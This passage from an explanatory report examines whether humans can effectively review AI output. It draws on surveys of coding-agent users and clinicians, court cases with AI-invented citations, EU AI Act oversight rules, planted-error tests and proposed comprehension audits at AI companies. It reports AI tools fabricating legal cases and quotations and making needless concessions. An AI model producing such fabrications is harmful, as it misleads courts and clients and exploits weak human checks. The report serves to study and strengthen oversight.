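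In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and 51 percent found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Yet 52 percent said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code. At least a fifth of the developers must have said both that line-by-line review could not keep up and that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. They may review carefully without reading every line, or they may overestimate how careful they are.

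Agents also ask permission for actions, such as deleting data or reading passwords, that a reviewer may never see in the finished code. Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven kinds of action without close review.

| Developers | Often approved at least one kind of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all code | 61% |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% |
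| Knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice | 70% |
| Knew of none | 43% |

The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance, but the difference between the last two is much larger and remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve more actions may also see more incidents, so the result doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI's failures is enough to make reviewers careful.

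Eighty-three percent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The respondents were volunteers and may not represent developers in general. The researchers discarded 251 of the 583 responses because they were completed suspiciously fast.

### Fear of losing skills

For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 152 nurses and 203 doctors in the United States in March 2026. Seventy percent of the nurses and 77 percent of the doctors were concerned about deskilling. With samples of this size, the difference could be due to chance.

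Other surveys give very different figures. According to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 88 percent of doctors were at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills to AI. In a survey covered by Diagnostic Imaging, 39 percent of respondents were concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills. The surveys differed in their respondents and questions, so they can't show whether concern is growing.

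The fear is also weak evidence that anyone has lost a skill. In Wolters Kluwer's survey a year earlier, 43 percent of doctors and 34 percent of nurses had never used AI at work. Many of the 2026 respondents therefore had little experience to judge AI's long-term effects, and were probably saying what they expected to happen. Even in colonoscopy, where researchers have measured performance without AI, the results are mixed.

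In the same survey, 73 percent of clinicians felt somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, and 77 percent said they verified AI output. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference software, so it has a commercial interest in verification. More importantly, nobody tested whether the confident clinicians were right. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* cites a Philips survey in which 65 percent of health professionals had corrected AI-generated misinformation. Many reviewers evidently catch some errors, but the figure does not measure how many they miss.

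### Invented cases in court filings

Courts keep some of the best records of failed review, because judges explain their decisions in writing and each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions from around the world, mostly ones in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

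The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, largely credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider invented material a major problem. His explanation is reasonable, but it would mean that lawyers are receiving fewer invented citations rather than checking more carefully.

Some of the decline may also disappear as he finds more cases. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, only about 700 of these cases were decided in that period, and the rest are older ones that he found late. The fourth-quarter count, 117 so far, is especially likely to rise.

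The database also records some errors much more reliably than others. A lawyer can gain by telling the judge that the other side has cited an invented case, but has every reason to keep quiet when the other side makes a needless concession. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or dropped good arguments. Anyone can detect an invented case with a free lookup tool, but it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case to catch a weak argument. Court records therefore mostly show failures that needed little domain competence to prevent. In February 2026, a US appeals court observed that these failures now often take the form of false quotations (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

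### Whether reviewers lacked knowledge, time or care

Lawyers know how to look up a case, so a lack of legal knowledge can explain few of the invented citations in their filings. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms involved, 90 percent were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. But small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so this figure doesn't show how much more likely they are to file invented citations. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, too little support and lawyers who did not understand that AI tools could be wrong.

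In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in New York filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. They said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, which may explain why they turned to ChatGPT, but not why they stood by the decisions when the court and the other side questioned them. ChatGPT had also invented the supposed copies they submitted in response. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

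Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who also had a specific warning. The defendants in a dispute over legal fees complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal claims in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Correcting the brief properly required reading the cited decisions, which is ordinary legal work, so a lack of time or care seems a likelier explanation than a lack of knowledge.

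Seniority does not prevent such mistakes either. A Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) describes a senior British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer in a web search, so she may not have thought of herself as reviewing AI output. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". In the United States, an interviewee told TechNewsWorld that two federal judges' AI-assisted opinions had been withdrawn after lawyers pointed out invented citations.

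Several causes seem to have contributed to the failed review of the Deloitte report. Deloitte did not follow its own review procedures, which suggests a lack of care, and the official who sent corrections three days before final delivery may have been short of time. Reviewers also needed to know welfare law to judge whether Carney's article supported the argument.

The department demanded its final payment back only after an outside expert had read the report and gone to the press. Few consultancy reports have a reader with the knowledge and motive to do that, so consulting may have fewer recorded failures than law simply because fewer people look for them.

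### Peer review as a record of capacity

Conference records show how many people were available for each job, but not which errors reviewers missed. Gan and Gan compared the 2024 and 2025 records of ICLR, the machine learning conference that tested AI feedback on reviews in 2025. Submissions rose by 59.8 percent, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviewers' reports and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 31.9 percent. As a result, submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. If each area chair had the same total time as before, they had about 18 percent less for each paper.

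The number of listed reviewers more than doubled in the same period, after ICLR introduced a reciprocal-reviewing requirement that did not apply to area chairs. Submissions per reviewer therefore fell by at least a fifth, while the load on area chairs grew. Recruiting more reviewers can leave the people who must reconcile their reports with more to do, and an organisation that counts only its total number of reviewers would miss this bottleneck.

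These figures don't show whether review quality fell. Area chairs may have worked longer hours or handled clear cases faster, and the new reviewers may have been more or less competent than the old ones. The figures also don't show how much of the increase in submissions was due to AI. To measure quality, the conference could assign some papers, including ones with planted errors, to several separate groups of reviewers and area chairs with different workloads, and count the errors each group catches.

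## Rules and tests meant to keep reviewers competent

The number of people assigned to review, which ICLR records, shows little about what they can catch. Lawmakers face the same difficulty when they require a human check on AI. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to appoint competent overseers. American rules for nuclear reactor operators go further by requiring a minimum amount of recent practice and a yearly test.

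### What the EU AI Act asks for

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. They probably don't cover most consultancy reports, legal briefs or ordinary code.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces Article 14, which requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

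The strictest rule covers software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work.

Neither article sets a standard of competence. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they can work without an automated tool.

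These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

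The same amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Even the old duty would have done little for reviewers' competence in their own fields, since it concerned knowledge of AI.

The European Commission plans further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A draft European standard on human oversight, listed by the German standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may offer less guidance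 on keeping a hospital's or law firm's reviewers in practice.

### The risk of false assurance

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that such rules can do harm. He wrote that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for, yet the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. Officials feel safe because a person is checking, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

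A hospital could do everything the law requires on paper by appointing a qualified radiologist, sending them on a course about automation bias and giving them full power to overrule the software. The radiologist could still follow wrong advice. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists rarely gave the right rating after receiving wrong advice.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways an inspector could check compliance. The first is to use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but the inspector can end up certifying oversight that does not work. The second is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice and correct errors. This takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the AI. Langer and colleagues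 suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the result is unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass.

Gaube and colleagues respond to the same worry by defining oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. In doing so, they largely concede Green's point about rules that require only a person's presence. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to submit it to public review, before adopting an algorithm.

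A rule can also help even when the detection rate is low, because a duty to give competent people authority could put someone like Rudge in a position to act. Green's objection is therefore strongest where a government allows the AI because a human check is promised, and weaker where an organisation would use the AI anyway.

The Act's provision on automation bias looks weak on either view, because awareness is hard to measure and flawed advice still lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's study.

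### Rules that count practice

American nuclear regulations count recent work as part of competence. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to stay active, according to Gan and Gan. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

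An inspector can easily check these numbers, but the activity counted may not be the one that maintains the skill. A pilot can make three landings and leave the autopilot on for most of each flight. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations and training. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA could not easily determine how often pilots flew manually and had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation stayed proficient at flying without it.

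A law firm that copied the reactor rule by requiring 56 hours of review per quarter could make the same mistake, because a lawyer could meet the requirement by approving AI drafts unread. Gan and Gan instead propose a minimum amount of *unaided* checking, with a regular test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the share of errors that staff need to catch, so firms with different risks could require different amounts of practice.

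This version is only a proposal, and the evidence for practice rules in general is indirect because it comes mainly from observational studies of pilots.

### Planted errors as a test and as training

Airports test security screeners during ordinary work. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns immediately afterwards that it was fake, whether or not they spotted it. Screeners therefore get regular feedback, which most reviewers of AI output lack.

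Planted weapons also make threats less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did.

In a follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity had changed people's threshold for reporting a tool but not their sensitivity. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again. This is good evidence that planted errors can counteract the habit of approving everything, but it gives no reason to expect that they teach someone to recognise an error they do not understand. The volunteers were also looking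 for objects in pictures, which is a very different task from judging a legal argument.

An organisation has to decide how many errors to plant. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 outputs a week, of which 1 percent contain a real error. If the organisation plants errors in another 1 percent, it needs 50 weeks to collect 100 test cases. If it plants them in 10 percent, it needs only five weeks, but the reviewer meets errors about 11 times as often as they would with none planted, and will probably check more carefully. The measured detection rate would then be higher than the reviewer's rate on work without planted errors. Reviewers may also come to distrust the AI, as Bainbridge warned.

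Making the errors realistic is harder still, because the errors that take the most domain competence to catch also take the most to plant. For research written by AI, Gan and Gan suggest planting a reversed sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data that has leaked into the training data. Each of these has a clear right answer. In the Deloitte report, a tester could have planted an invented book in a minute. To plant a real article that does not support the argument, as critics said of Carney's, the tester would need to know welfare law and would need a second expert to confirm that the citation is wrong.

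An organisation could test reviewers by planting mistakes that its AI has actually made. These are more realistic than invented errors, but its records contain only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the test would leave out the ones that are hardest to spot. It could also ask an AI to write the errors, but they might be of a kind that AI can easily recognise. Either way, the organisation needs a reliable record of what it planted, so that it can remove any errors reviewers miss before they end up in a court filing or a patient's notes.

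### Testing people with and without the checker

Gan and Gan propose a testing protocol that could show whether reviewers are competent and whether they make good use of their automated checker. An organisation first specifies which errors reviewers must catch and what information they would still have if the checker failed. It then assembles new cases that independent experts have judged, some with errors and some without, and tests the same reviewers on them with and without the checker. It also scores the checker alone.

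The test uses d′², the scale on which independent evidence adds up in Gan and Gan's model. In the table's example, everyone wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct outputs. The first three rows use Gan and Gan's illustrative values, and the last shows a hypothetical test result.

| Who checks | Errors caught | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
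| Both, if people use all the independent evidence | 91% | 2.99 | 8.96 |
| Both, as measured | 85% | 2.68 | 7.19 |

The checker should add 6.25 to the score of people working alone, but it adds only 4.48. People may defer to the checker even when their own judgement is better. They may also catch the same errors as the checker, so that combining the two adds little. The test measures the combined effect of both problems but cannot separate them. A manager who knew only that the team caught 85 percent of errors with the checker would not notice the shortfall.

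Giving the same test to people without specialist training can show how much of the reviewers' score comes from domain competence. Repeating the tests with new cases, and recording how much unaided practice each person had in between, gives an estimate of how quickly the skill fades. New cases from current work can also reveal that the checker itself has deteriorated, for instance because the work has changed since its developers built it.

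The main obstacle is imprecision. A test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so a reviewer who scores 1.65 could plausibly have a true value from about 1.16 to 2.13. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, that reviewer could be catching between 31 and 69 percent of errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the correct cases, because the reviewer wrongly rejects only about five of them. Using 400 correct cases instead of 100 lowers the standard error to 0.16.

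A gradual decline is much harder to detect. In Gan and Gan's example, a reviewer who stops practising loses 0.37 from d′² in one period, while a single test with 100 cases of each kind has a standard error of about 0.8 on that scale. An organisation would need to test about 70 reviewers twice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that loss, even if they all lost skill at the same rate. After five periods without practice, the loss would be 1.37, and testing about five reviewers twice would be enough. Testing a whole team once a year may therefore be more informative than testing one person every month.

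The tests also take a lot of time. Qazi's physicians had 12.5 minutes per case. At that rate, one person would need about 42 hours for 200 cases, and twice that if they did one set with the checker and another without it. Radiologists can read images much faster, so the protocol suits them better than it suits people who review long reports.

Gan and Gan describe these as proposed assessment questions, not a validated standard. The d′ measure is well established, but no organisation has yet used the whole protocol to track its reviewers. Gan and Gan suggest a trial in which teams receive a checking tool in random order and take unaided tests throughout. This would help separate the tool's effect from other changes over time, which the Polish colonoscopy study could not do.

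### Working without AI on purpose

The most common recommendation is to make people work without AI at regular intervals. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, recommends that institutions require structured practice without the system, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". The comparison overstates the American aviation rules, since the FAA only encouraged manual flying. The article reports no test of whether such practice works for reviewers.

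In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors in effect had regular days without AI, and their unaided detection still fell. Unless a change in patients explains the fall, those days were not enough to maintain their skill, and the doctors may have needed feedback on what they missed.

Some skills may also survive without such days. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. They leave open whether generative AI is different, because it takes over composing an argument as well as calculating. An organisation could measure its reviewers' unaided performance to find out whether it has a problem before paying for a remedy.

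On days without AI, the people the work is meant to serve lose the benefit of the software. If a hospital gained 4.9 points of adenoma detection from its software, as the American veterans' hospitals did, and turned it off one day in ten, its doctors would find adenomas in about five fewer patients per 1,000. Even if these days completely prevented a six-point loss in unaided detection, patients would gain overall only if the software was unavailable for other reasons in more than about 8 percent of procedures. Both effects are uncertain, but on these figures a day without AI is hard to justify where outages are rare and the software helps a lot.

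Simulation avoids that problem because no patient or client depends on the result. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. This is evidence that people can learn from simulated work, but it concerns learning clinical skills, while reviewers need to retain the ability to catch errors. Designed exercises also may not reproduce the variety of ordinary cases.

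Simulated document review could be cheap to run. A firm could give its lawyers old briefs with planted errors, ask them to find the errors without AI, and go over the ones they missed. This would give the lawyers practice and feedback, and it would measure the share of errors they catch, although they might take more care than usual because they would know they were being tested.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

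*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a different kind of test for leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the new code and employees may approve work they do not understand. In a comprehension audit, an independent expert picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

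The auditors first study the work themselves, then give the team only short notice of the meeting so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. They have to explain how the system works, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what their experiments showed. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands. Each important aspect of the work must have at least one team member who can answer questions about it.

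A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. If it fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. The company must not punish individuals for a poor result, and teams can appeal.

The audits sample the work. If a share f of projects would fail, the probability that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

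1 − (1 − f)^n

If 25 percent of projects should fail, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent should fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. The formula assumes that auditors never pass a team that should fail. Even if that is true, 17 passes in a row would not be very reassuring, because a company where 10 percent of projects should fail would get that result about one time in six.

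Bodkin and colleagues have not yet run an audit. They estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or about 45 per audit, and company staff about 150 hours. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the gaps.

Bodkin and colleagues' own data cover 224 organisations with public AI code. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate for code with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for other code. Reviewers may be paying less attention to each line, but they may also have less to criticise or have moved their discussions elsewhere. The proposed audits have some experimental support. In a 1996 study that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and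 showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit could improve review even in teams that auditors never visit.

People who understand a piece of work can still miss errors in it. The NASA scientists could have explained their own papers to an examiner, but nearly all of them at first missed invented details in citations of those papers. An engineer who approved code without reading it would fail an audit, but one who understood the design could pass despite having missed a serious bug. Planting errors in teams' work before their audits would show whether the teams that explain their work best also catch the most errors.
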